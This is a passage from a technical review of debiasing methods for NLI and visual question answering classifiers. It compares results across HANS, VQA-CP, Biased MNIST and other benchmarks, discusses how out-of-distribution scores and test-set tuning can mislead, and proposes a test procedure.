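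This mechanism could explain why HANS accuracy fell after debiasing against length, and why accuracy on surface patterns fell after debiasing against overlap. The scores fit the explanation but don't prove it. Designers can check part of the explanation before training by counting how often two suspected shortcuts fail on the same examples.

### Debiasing against several shortcuts together

One response is to include every known shortcut in the loss. Liu and colleagues tried this with their three bias-only models, multiplying either the example weights or the probabilities. They also tried keeping the losses separate and combining the predictions, at test time, of the three models they had already debiased by reweighting, each for one shortcut.

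| Test | Plain BERT | Multiplied weights | Product of all experts | Three debiased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Word meaning | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Added length | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
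| General average | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Both single-loss combinations scored below plain BERT on HANS, although word overlap was one of the shortcuts they targeted. Multiplying the weights gave lower accuracy than targeting any of the three shortcuts alone. Targeting every known bias can therefore undo the gain from the one bias-only model that worked.

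The invented datasets show one way this can happen. If a second model gives a pair weight 0.32 when overlap is right and 0.68 when it is wrong, multiplying the two sets of weights makes both shortcuts useless only in the middle dataset, where they fail independently. In the left dataset, length is still right for 56% of the effective data and overlap for 60%. In the right dataset, the figures are 43% and 39%, so both shortcuts are now wrong more often than right. Multiplying the weights also shrinks the effective data, with the 1,000 pairs counting for only 130 to 151 in total, compared with 320 when reweighting against length alone.

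The overall HANS score of 54.6% could reflect either kind of error. Separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed pairs would distinguish them.

Combining three finished models did best. The combination matched or beat plain BERT on every test except the one with misleading words, and it scored higher on HANS than any of its three models did alone (69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%). But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the baseline is a single BERT. Three plain models together would probably also beat one on some of these tests, and the 1-point gain on MNLI looks like an ordinary effect of combining models.

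The gain on HANS is harder to explain this way. In another experiment, the team combined three plain RoBERTa models trained on four inference datasets. Accuracy rose from 90.4% to 90.6% on MNLI but fell from 79.6% to 77.5% on HANS. Debiasing therefore probably accounts for much of the HANS gain, though three plain BERT models would be a better control. Combining three models also takes three times the computation at test time.

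*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reports better results from a single loss. The debiased focal loss gained 0.8 points on MNLI-hard and 7.2 on HANS when it used two bias-only models at once, one for hypothesis wording and one for word overlap. When it used only the model matched to each test set, the gains were 1.4 and 7.4. The product of experts also kept most of its gains when the two models were combined. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by less than 0.2 points with either method.

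This paper also found that debiasing against one shortcut had little effect on accuracy on tests of the other. Debiasing against hypothesis wording lowered HANS accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points, within the normal variation between runs. Debiasing against overlap raised MNLI-hard accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, whereas Liu and colleagues had seen losses on their tests of hypothesis wording.

Several differences could explain why joint debiasing worked in one study and not in the other. The formula for the product is the same in both, but Liu and colleagues included the length classifier, which lowered HANS accuracy even when used alone. The focal loss averages the bias-only predictions before computing a weight, so its weights don't shrink with every added shortcut. The overlap model in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* also used more information, including the sentence's grammatical structure and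 the similarity of BERT's word vectors. Neither study changed these factors one at a time. The favourable result also comes from tests that match the two targeted biases, so it doesn't show what happens with a third bias.

In question answering, *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) weights each training example according to several biases and how strong each one is in the training data. It reports better scores on both the original domain and others, and attributes the improvement to modelling the biases together, weighting them by strength, and knowledge distillation. Weighting by strength might have helped Liu and colleagues, whose loss treated a 41% length classifier the same as a 60% hypothesis classifier. According to Utama and colleagues, the question-answering study also found that debiasing against a single bias made reading comprehension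 models significantly worse on other datasets.

### Other datasets for the same task

Tests on other datasets show whether a debiased model does better on sentences from a different source, written and labelled under different rules. They don't target a particular shortcut. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets besides MNLI. One was QQP, where duplicate questions counted as entailment and other pairs as neutral. Both of its debiasing methods beat plain training on all ten.

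| Target dataset | Plain BERT | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 67.6 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
| SPR | 59.9 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| QQP | 67.8 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| SICK | 57.1 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 54.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Average gain on all ten | – | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| MNLI, two versions | 74.4 and 74.0 | 73.6 and 74.0 | 73.6 and 73.5 |

The individual gains ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 points with the focal loss and from 0.2 to 3.8 with the product. On MNLI, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 0.8 points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* had expected no gain there because MNLI and SNLI have similar biases.

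The team chose the debiasing strength for each target from seven values, using labelled development data from that target. Plain training has no such setting to tune. Even if the strength made no real difference, the best of seven runs would score about 1.35 points above the average, assuming that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point and that the best run on the development data is also the best on the test data. Selection could therefore produce average gains of about the size reported. It is less likely to explain the gains of 3.8 points on SciTail and 2.6 on SPR. It also produced no gain on MNLI, though scores on such a large dataset may vary less.

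Belinkov and colleagues had tuned their adversary in the same way when it gained accuracy on nine of 12 datasets. They then asked where debiasing should help. Removing SNLI's biases from a model lowers its accuracy on a target with the same biases, but should raise it on a target whose biases are different or absent.

A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored about 10 points higher on MNLI than always guessing the most common label would, so the two datasets share some of the wording that gives away the label. On the other targets in this comparison, it scored below that baseline. The mismatch was largest on SPR, a dataset that other researchers generated automatically from annotations for a different language task. The model trained on SNLI scored over 50 points lower there than a hypothesis-only model trained on SPR itself. The adversary's largest gain, 6.5 points, was also on SPR,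 while on MNLI it gained 1.4 to 1.7 points.

SciTail's biases differ from those of SNLI, yet adversarial training at first lowered accuracy on it by half a point. With stronger adversarial settings, accuracy rose by 2.7 points instead. The stronger settings also raised the gain on SICK from 1.8 to 11.0 points and on FN+, another automatically generated dataset, from 1.6 to 5.4. But accuracy fell by 1.8 points on the ordinary SNLI test, by 4.2 on SNLI-hard and by 2.2 on JOCI, a dataset of common-sense inferences. No single strength suited every dataset, so a designer who has no labelled data from the target to tune it on can't expect the largest of these gains.

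SICK is also a poor measure of progress. Always giving the most common label yields 56.7% accuracy. The 11-point gain brought accuracy only to 36.6%, and the debiased BERT models in the table score hardly more than that baseline, between 57% and 58%.

When some labelled target data is available, training on it is an alternative to tuning. Belinkov and colleagues took models trained on SNLI and trained them further on increasing amounts of target data. Starting from a debiased model was usually better on SICK, especially with very little target data, but made almost no difference on MNLI.

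Utama and colleagues ran the cleanest transfer test, because they did no tuning on the target test sets. They trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation and compared two bias-only models, one built from overlap features and the other trained on a small sample.

| Target dataset | Plain BERT | Overlap features | Small sample | Small sample, gradually weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
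| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Average | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

With this method, the overlap features raised HANS accuracy by about 8 points but raised the average across the four datasets here by only 0.4, with losses on two of them. The small-sample models gained on all four. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once generalises better than targeting one, and their small-sample models rely on both overlap and hypothesis wording. But much of the small-sample models' advantage comes from SICK. Without it, the average gains are 0.1 points for the overlap features, 0.4 for the small sample and 0.7 for its weakened version.

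Liu and colleagues used the same four sources and found a loss of more than 1 point after debiasing against overlap. The choice of method could matter, because confidence regularisation keeps every training example, while reweighting and product of experts suppress many of them. The studies also used different versions of RTE and scored the diagnostic set differently, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

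### Images with several shortcuts

It is hard to know how many shortcuts a dataset of natural text contains. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduces Biased MNIST, an image dataset with seven controlled shortcuts. Each image is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them. The shortcuts are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the texture and its colour, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each digit has a typical value for each of these properties. That value appears in 70% of the digit's training images but only 10% of its test images, which is chance for ten possible values.

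They compared seven debiasing methods with plain training. Five of them use labels for the shortcut:

- Group upweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of class and shortcut.
- Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates training on the combination with the highest loss.
- RUBi's mask receives the shortcut's label here in place of the question.
- The adversary predicts the shortcut here instead of the class.
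- Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the class equally well in every group.

The other two, *Learning from Failure* and spectral decoupling, don't require such labels. Spectral decoupling penalises large raw output scores so that one dominant feature doesn't stop the model from learning the others.

The table gives accuracy averaged over groups, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. For GQA, a visual question answering dataset, the score is the mean of the accuracies on frequent and rare answers. On Biased MNIST and GQA, the methods that need labels received one kind of label at a time, and their scores are averages over the kinds.

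| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi's mask | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Adversary | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

On CelebA, which has a single labelled shortcut, three of the five label-based methods gained about 7 or 8 points. On Biased MNIST and GQA, all five scored below plain training. The team chose the settings by accuracy on unbiased validation data, so weak debiasing can't easily explain the losses. But the CelebA and GQA scores come from single runs, so small differences on those two datasets mean little.

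Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much accuracy on Biased MNIST differed between images with a shortcut's typical value and images without it. With group upweighting, group DRO and RUBi's mask, the gap was small for the labelled shortcut and large for the hidden ones. With the adversary, the gaps were similar for both. The seven properties vary separately, so making one shortcut useless leaves the other six as reliable as before, as in the middle column of the invented counts.

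The team added shortcut labels one by one, starting with the shortcut that plain training exploited most, until the methods had all seven. All five label-based methods stayed below plain training throughout, and three got worse as labels were added. One reason is that useful examples become scarce. Only about one image in 4,600 breaks all seven shortcuts ($0.3^7 \approx 0.0002$), and seven properties with ten values each have ten million possible combinations.

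The same difficulty appears in GQA, where no one can list all the biases. RUBi's mask reached 44.1%, close to plain training, when the label only distinguished frequent from rare answers. It fell to 5.6% when the label was the type of answer, which gives 115 groups. The adversary fell from 42.9% with the frequent-or-rare label to 10.7% with the finest grouping, which has over 133,000 groups.

The network also affects which shortcuts matter. The convolutional network in these experiments made little use of the digit's position, with accuracy gaps of 2 to 9 points. When the team added layers that encode position, the gaps grew to between 11 and 26 points. A list of shortcuts that is complete for one main model may therefore be incomplete for a more capable one.

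Methods without bias labels don't need a list, but their gains don't transfer reliably either. *Learning from Failure* gained 14.6 points on Biased MNIST and lost 2.5 on CelebA. Jeon and colleagues report a similar contrast on two sets of photographs. On BAR, where actions correlate with places, *Learning from Failure* reached 48.2%, compared with 35.3% for plain training. On NICO, which tests classification under changed conditions, it reached 40.2%, while plain training reached 42.6%. A method that uses several bias-only models did better on both, with 62.0% on BAR and 52.8% on NICO. Adding one expert per label raised these scores to 64.2% and 54.1%.

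## How can an out-of-distribution score mislead?

A classifier can gain accuracy on an out-of-distribution test without making better use of the evidence. The best-documented case is VQA-CP, the visual question answering benchmark. In 2020, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* described three faults in the way researchers used it:

1. Most methods exploited the way the benchmark's designers had split the data, which roughly inverts each question type's answer frequencies between training and test.
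2. Nearly all teams chose settings or a stopping time by the score on the test set, because the benchmark has no official validation set.
3. Most teams measured in-distribution accuracy on a second copy of the model, which they had retrained on VQA v2.

### Doing the opposite of the training data

Suppose, for one type of question, 90% of the training answers are "yes" and the rest are "no", but only 10% of the test answers are "yes". The table gives the expected accuracy of four rules that never use the image.

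| Rule | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90% | 10% |
| Always "no" | 10% | 90% |
| Guess with the training frequencies | 82% | 18% |
| Guess with the inverted frequencies | 18% | 82% |

Inverting the frequencies means taking their reciprocals, 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, and rescaling them to sum to 1. The result is 10% "yes" and 90% "no".

The team tried four deliberately crude baselines on the real benchmark. Two of them guess at random for each question type, one with the training frequencies and the other with the inverted ones. The third runs an ordinary trained network and discards its favourite answer, so that its second choice wins. The fourth, a random-image regulariser, resembles the random-premise method for natural language inference. It adds a copy of the training questions with images from other questions, and penalises the network for giving the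 original answer $a$ a high probability:

$$L = L_{\text{main}}(q, v) + \lambda\,\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(f(q, \tilde v)\bigr)_a.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $v$ is its image, $\tilde v$ is a random image, and $f$ is the network's raw scores. This penalty applies most often to answers that are common in training, so a large $\lambda$ trains the network to avoid them.

The table compares these baselines with published methods. The last two columns give in-distribution accuracy, first for the same model on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, then for a copy retrained on VQA v2.

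| System | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out questions | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary and entropy term | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | – | 62.75 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | – | 61.16 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | – | 63.26 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | – | 56.35 |
| Plain network | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
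| Random answers | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 | 31.98 |
| Inverted random answers | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| Top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

Inverted guessing beats every published method in the table on yes/no and number questions without using the images. It fails on the other questions because they have too many plausible answers. Masking the top answer nearly doubles the plain network's yes/no accuracy but halves its accuracy on held-out questions.

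Judging by the scores, about 29% of the test questions have yes/no answers, 15% have numbers and 56% have other answers. A simple classifier can recognise the answer type of more than 99% of questions, so a designer could use inverted guessing for yes/no and number questions and the plain network for the rest. That system would score about 56% overall, more than any published method in the table, without learning anything new about images.

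Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty scores 13 points above the plain network, and about 11.5 of those points come from yes/no and number questions. With random images and λ = 12, these questions account for almost the entire 16.6-point gain. A method can score well on them either by using the image or by merely inverting the answer frequencies, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

The team therefore recommends analysing only the "other" questions, which are hard to guess. When it trained and tested on these alone, the random-image regulariser with λ = 4 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. This gain is more believable, but still slightly overestimated, because the team followed the common practice of using the test score to choose when to stop training.

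### What retraining conceals

On the held-out questions, the regulariser with λ = 12 lowers accuracy by 10.5 points. After the model is retrained on VQA v2, the drop appears to be only 2.7 points.

The difference arises because VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers. "Yes" and "no" are therefore about equally common, so inverting their frequencies changes little. On the yes/no questions of VQA v2, inverted guessing scores 64.11% and ordinary guessing scores 65.55%. On the held-out VQA-CP questions, inverted guessing scores 55.36% and ordinary guessing scores 70.10%.

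The small drops in VQA v2 accuracy that many papers report are therefore weak evidence that a method preserves ordinary accuracy, because they come from a model that learned from different data and had much less bias to reverse.

### Right gains for the wrong reasons

A real gain can also have a different cause from the one the method's designers propose. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that train a network to look at the right part of an image. HINT uses maps of where people looked when they answered the question to rank regions of the image by importance. It penalises the network if ranking the regions by their effect on its answer gives a different order. SCR uses written explanations to identify the important regions, and penalises the network if other regions have more influence on the correct answer.

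Both methods raise accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 9 points, averaged over five runs. To test whether the cues caused the gains, the team repeated the training with reversed importance scores, which taught the network to attend to irrelevant regions, and then with random scores.

| Cues in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
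| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, new in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of region made no measurable difference. The variants using relevant cues and those using the alternatives also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 90% agreement. Even with relevant cues, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

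All the variants had training accuracies of 70% to 76%, compared with 84% for the plain network. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by reducing the network's reliance on which answers were common in training. They tested this with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied the penalty to a fixed 1% of the data, the network scored 48.9%, about as good as with HINT and SCR.

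This supports their conclusion that the cues are unnecessary, but it doesn't fully explain the gain. If the penalty applies to all the data with the same weight as the ordinary loss, the combined loss is lowest when every answer has half its usual score, which would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. Yet this version also reached 48.2%, so the improvement must depend on how training proceeds before it reaches that minimum.

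*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends visual grounding by arguing that earlier experiments used poor cues. In its GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with image features that contained all the relevant information, and more than half of the objects that the usual matching by location marked as relevant were irrelevant. If the cues in VQA-CP were similarly poor, the "relevant" condition was a weak test of what good cues could do. Even so, the gains that HINT and SCR achieved on VQA-CP aren't evidence of better grounding.

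### Hard subsets

SNLI-hard and similar subsets contain only examples that a bias-only classifier got wrong. A rule that rejects that classifier's label and guesses between the other two would score 50% on the subset without reading the premise, compared with 33% for random guessing. The same rule would score 0% on the easy pairs and about 17% on the full test set. In a task with two labels, it would score 100% on the hard subset.

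A debiased model can benefit without going this far. Any bias against the label that the hypothesis suggests lowers accuracy on easy pairs and raises it on hard ones. Designers can detect an extreme case by checking whether a model does better on hard pairs than on easy ones. None of the SNLI models discussed so far does, but InferSent with the debiased focal loss scores almost equally on both. Hard subsets probably contain more ambiguous and mislabelled pairs, so even an unbiased model should do somewhat worse on them. Equal scores may therefore already indicate over-correction.

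### HANS by label

The two labels in HANS are equally common, but overall accuracy can still hide a difference in accuracy between them. The averages below are calculated from an appendix by Clark and colleagues, which gives BERT's accuracy for each label and kind of overlap. The last column covers only pairs whose hypothesis reorders words from the premise, and it weights both labels equally.

| Training of BERT | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | All pairs | Reordered words |
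|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 | 72.7 |
| Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 72.7 |
| Product of experts | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 75.5 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.1 | 78.5 |

The scores are averages of eight runs, and the standard error of an overall gain is about 1 to 1.5 points, so the gains from reweighting and the product are unlikely to be due to chance. But the product's 45-point gain on non-entailed pairs comes with a 34-point loss on entailed ones. On pairs with reordered words, reweighting gained nothing on average and the product lost 5 points, although results vary so much between runs that this loss could be chance. Both methods mainly made BERT answer "non-entailment" more often on these pairs, and their overall improvement comes from the other two kinds of overlap.

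For their own version of the product, He and colleagues report little harm to entailed pairs. They give an F1 score for each label instead of accuracy, which may explain much of the disagreement. F1 for entailment also rises when a model stops labeling non-entailed pairs as entailed. Calculated from Clark and colleagues' averages, F1 for entailment falls only from 72% to 67% under the product, while accuracy on entailed pairs falls from 98% to 65%.

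Averaging accuracy over the two labels shows when a model always gives the same answer, but a gain can still come from moving the threshold between answers. Suppose plain BERT gives "entailment" a probability of 99% on the entailed pairs and 90% on the others. It answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%. If a designer lowered its entailment score by a constant, so that it answered "entailment" only when the original probability was above 95%, it would score 100% without having learned anything new. Plain BERT with an adjusted threshold would therefore be a useful baseline on HANS.

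HANS also contains only pairs with high word overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) measured BERT's accuracy at different levels of overlap. With full overlap, BERT scored 99.7% on entailed pairs and 13.3% on non-entailed ones. With 20% to 40% overlap, it scored 64.5% and 95.1%, so BERT also treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. A model that simply predicts "entailment" less often would gain accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS and probably lose accuracy on entailed pairs with few shared words.

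Editing individual inputs gives a more direct test. Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to remove a suspected cue from a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, then measure how the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue changes. If the probability falls, the classifier relied on the cue. Their procedure discards cues whose removal raises the probability, because it is designed to find only cues that the classifier uses as evidence for the label. In a debiased classifier, though, such a rise would suggest that the classifier had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the label.

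### Nine shifts instead of one

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built the VQA-VS benchmark to address the three faults in work on VQA-CP. The benchmark splits VQA v2 at random into training, validation and in-distribution test sets, then draws nine out-of-distribution sets from the test set. Each of the nine targets one shortcut. Some shortcuts depend on the question type or on words in the question, such as "grass", which often goes with the answer "green". Others depend on objects in the image, or on combinations of words and objects.

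To build a test set for each shortcut, the team groups the test questions by the shortcut's cue, keeps the groups with uneven answer frequencies, and selects the questions with rare answers. Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty does well on VQA-CP but beat the plain network on only a few of the nine sets. Its VQA-CP score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles other shortcuts.

Yes/no questions are a partial exception to Si and colleagues' argument that leaving the training distribution in its natural state makes this design hard to exploit. Suppose a group has 80% "yes" and 20% "no". Under their rule, an answer counts as rare if it has fewer than 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer, so only the "no" questions enter the out-of-distribution set. Always answering "no" would score 100% on them. The main protection is running the same model on the in-distribution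 test, where this strategy would score 20% on that group.

### Choosing settings without the test set

Clark and colleagues tuned their entropy penalty on the test set. They had considered using development data with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets included any. This is a reasonable defence of an exploratory experiment, but a designer who doesn't know what the test data will look like can't expect the same score.

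Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) measured how much the choice of selection data matters. They compared plain training with eight methods for data from several domains (sources or conditions of collection) and tested each model on a domain absent from training. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. None of the methods uses a bias-only ensemble, but the selection problem is the same. The table gives accuracy on a version of the coloured digits, averaged over the three test domains.

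| Data for choosing the settings | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation led by almost 12 points when designers could select models using test-domain data, but had no lead when they selected by ordinary held-out accuracy. Holding out whole training domains, which resembles the option Clark and colleagues considered, gave the worst results for both methods, so a development set with a different shift can also mislead. Averaged across all seven datasets, no method beat plain training by more than 1 point under any of the three selection rules.

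The problem is particularly awkward for methods that claim to work without knowing the bias but choose their settings with group-labelled validation data, as *Just Train Twice* did. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) reran several such methods and chose settings by ordinary validation accuracy. They then divided the best worst-group accuracy that any setting achieved by the chosen model's worst-group accuracy, and called this ratio the price of unawareness. The table gives the chosen model's worst-group accuracy first, then the approximate best that the ratio implies.

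| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 44.9 / 46 | 34.8 / 35 | 47.0 / 47 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 51.1 / 68 | 40.0 / 67 | 48.5 / 62 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 44.5 / 60 | 37.8 / 47 | 57.2 / 62 |

On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* could have gained about 14 points over plain training with the right settings, but ordinary validation picked settings that gained nothing. With the selected settings, the method scores more than 40 points lower on Waterbirds and CelebA than other work reports. Selection can't account for the whole gap, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also used a small image network and only 15% of the CelebA training data. *Just Train Twice* still beat plain training under the same selection rule on another digit task, which asks whether a digit is even or odd, scoring 79.3% against 56.0%.

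They give two reasons why ordinary validation favours biased models. First, the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that uses it scores well. Second, stopping early can make this worse. During part of training on Waterbirds, accuracy was still rising on bias-conflicting examples but temporarily fell on the much more numerous bias-aligned ones. This lowered average validation accuracy, so a rule that stops training at the first decline would keep the more biased model.

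Their own method has no debiasing settings to choose. It records every training example's loss throughout a first round of training, splits each class into two clusters based on these records, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size. A new model is then trained on the balanced data. The new model reached 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, compared with 68.5% and 85.7% for group DRO, which uses group labels in training.

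Researchers disagree about how to choose a method's settings when it has them. Si and colleagues argue for in-distribution validation, because a designer would have no information about the shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, reply that better out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes requires lower in-distribution accuracy, and that this rule then necessarily misses the best models. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) gives a small example of the problem. The researchers produced several debiased versions of MNLI and used development-set accuracy to pick one for further training with the product of experts. This picked the version called Z-Aug, but the HANS score the paper highlights, 67.69%, is for another version.

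In-distribution selection estimates the performance a designer can achieve without knowing the shift, while test-set selection estimates what the method could achieve with ideal settings. Both estimates are useful if a paper labels them clearly.

Designers can also decide in advance how much in-distribution accuracy they are willing to lose, then choose the strongest debiasing within that limit. The random-image regulariser shows how this might work on the "other" questions of VQA-CP. Choosing λ by in-distribution accuracy alone gives λ = 0, which means no debiasing, and a test accuracy of 45.96%. Allowing a 2-point loss gives λ = 3 and a test accuracy of 47.79%, close to the best score of 47.95%. This is only one dataset, and the right limit depends on how much accuracy the shortcut provides, which designers may not know.

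### A test procedure

These faults suggest the following procedure for a debiasing experiment:

1. Fix the selection data and the selection rule before running any test. Give plain training the same number of trials as the new method, or better tuning may look like debiasing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. If a team also reports settings chosen on the test distribution, it should label those results, limit the number of trials and use only the final checkpoint of each run.

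2. Use one checkpoint for every test, in distribution and out. On VQA-CP, this means holding out some training questions instead of retraining on VQA v2, which concealed most of the regulariser's loss.

3. Add a second shift of a different kind, one that played no part in the design of the bias-only model. For word overlap, this could include entailed pairs with few shared words as well as a test of hypothesis wording. A model that has only learned to reverse one shortcut has no reason to improve on both.

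4. Repeat the experiment with several random seeds, including the choice of settings. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the product of experts and confidence regularisation have almost the same average on HANS, with spreads of ±2.6 and ±1.2 points, so a single run could easily put either method ahead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, because a method can also win through a lucky draw of settings.

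5. Report scores separately for each label or answer type, and for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. On HANS, this shows how much accuracy on entailed pairs a method gives up. On VQA-CP, it shows whether the gain extends to questions that are hard to guess.

6. Include trivial baselines that exploit the construction of the test. For VQA-CP, these are inverted guessing and masking the top answer. For a hard subset, the baseline is a rule that rejects the bias-only model's label, and for HANS it is plain BERT with an adjusted threshold. If the method uses extra information, such as image regions, another run should replace that information with random values. A gain that these baselines match is not evidence that the classifier has learned to use the intended features.

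## Do larger pretrained models and simpler remedies do as well?

Designers can make a classifier more robust without training a bias-only model by starting from a better pretrained network, adding training data, or balancing their existing examples. On the usual test sets, each of these can match a BERT debiased with an ensemble, although balancing needs labels that a bias-only model does not.

### Larger models and more data

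Before debiasing, Liu and colleagues tested various ordinary networks trained on MNLI. BERT-large has 340 million weights, about three times as many as BERT-base, the version used in most debiasing experiments. RoBERTa comes in the same two designs but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The scores are medians of three runs.

| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
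|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Word meaning | 85.6 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 88.6 |
| General average | 58.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.9 |

Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base raises HANS accuracy by 8 points, slightly more than debiasing BERT-base against word overlap did in the same study. It also raises every other score in the table, which debiasing did not, and the classifier takes about as much compute to run. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, but designers can download the pretrained network, so fine-tuning RoBERTa-base takes them about as much compute as debiasing BERT-base. RoBERTa-large gains another 8 points on HANS.

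More labelled data also helped, up to a point. The three datasets added to MNLI were SNLI, DNLI (converted from other language tasks) and ANLI, for which annotators wrote examples meant to make existing models fail.

| Training data for RoBERTa-base | Pairs | HANS | General average | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 87.4 |
| MNLI and SNLI | 942,000 | 73.3 | 61.7 | 87.4 |
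| MNLI, SNLI and DNLI | 1,192,000 | 75.1 | 61.8 | 87.7 |
| All four | 1,355,000 | 77.0 | 63.4 | 87.7 |

None of the three added datasets is good preparation for HANS by itself. RoBERTa-base scored 67.4% on HANS after training on SNLI alone, 57.9% after ANLI alone and 55.6% after DNLI alone. HANS scores vary enough between runs that each step in the table could be chance, but the total gain of 5 points is more convincing. RoBERTa-large gained nothing on HANS from the merged data (80.0% before, 79.6% after), though its general average rose by about 1 point.

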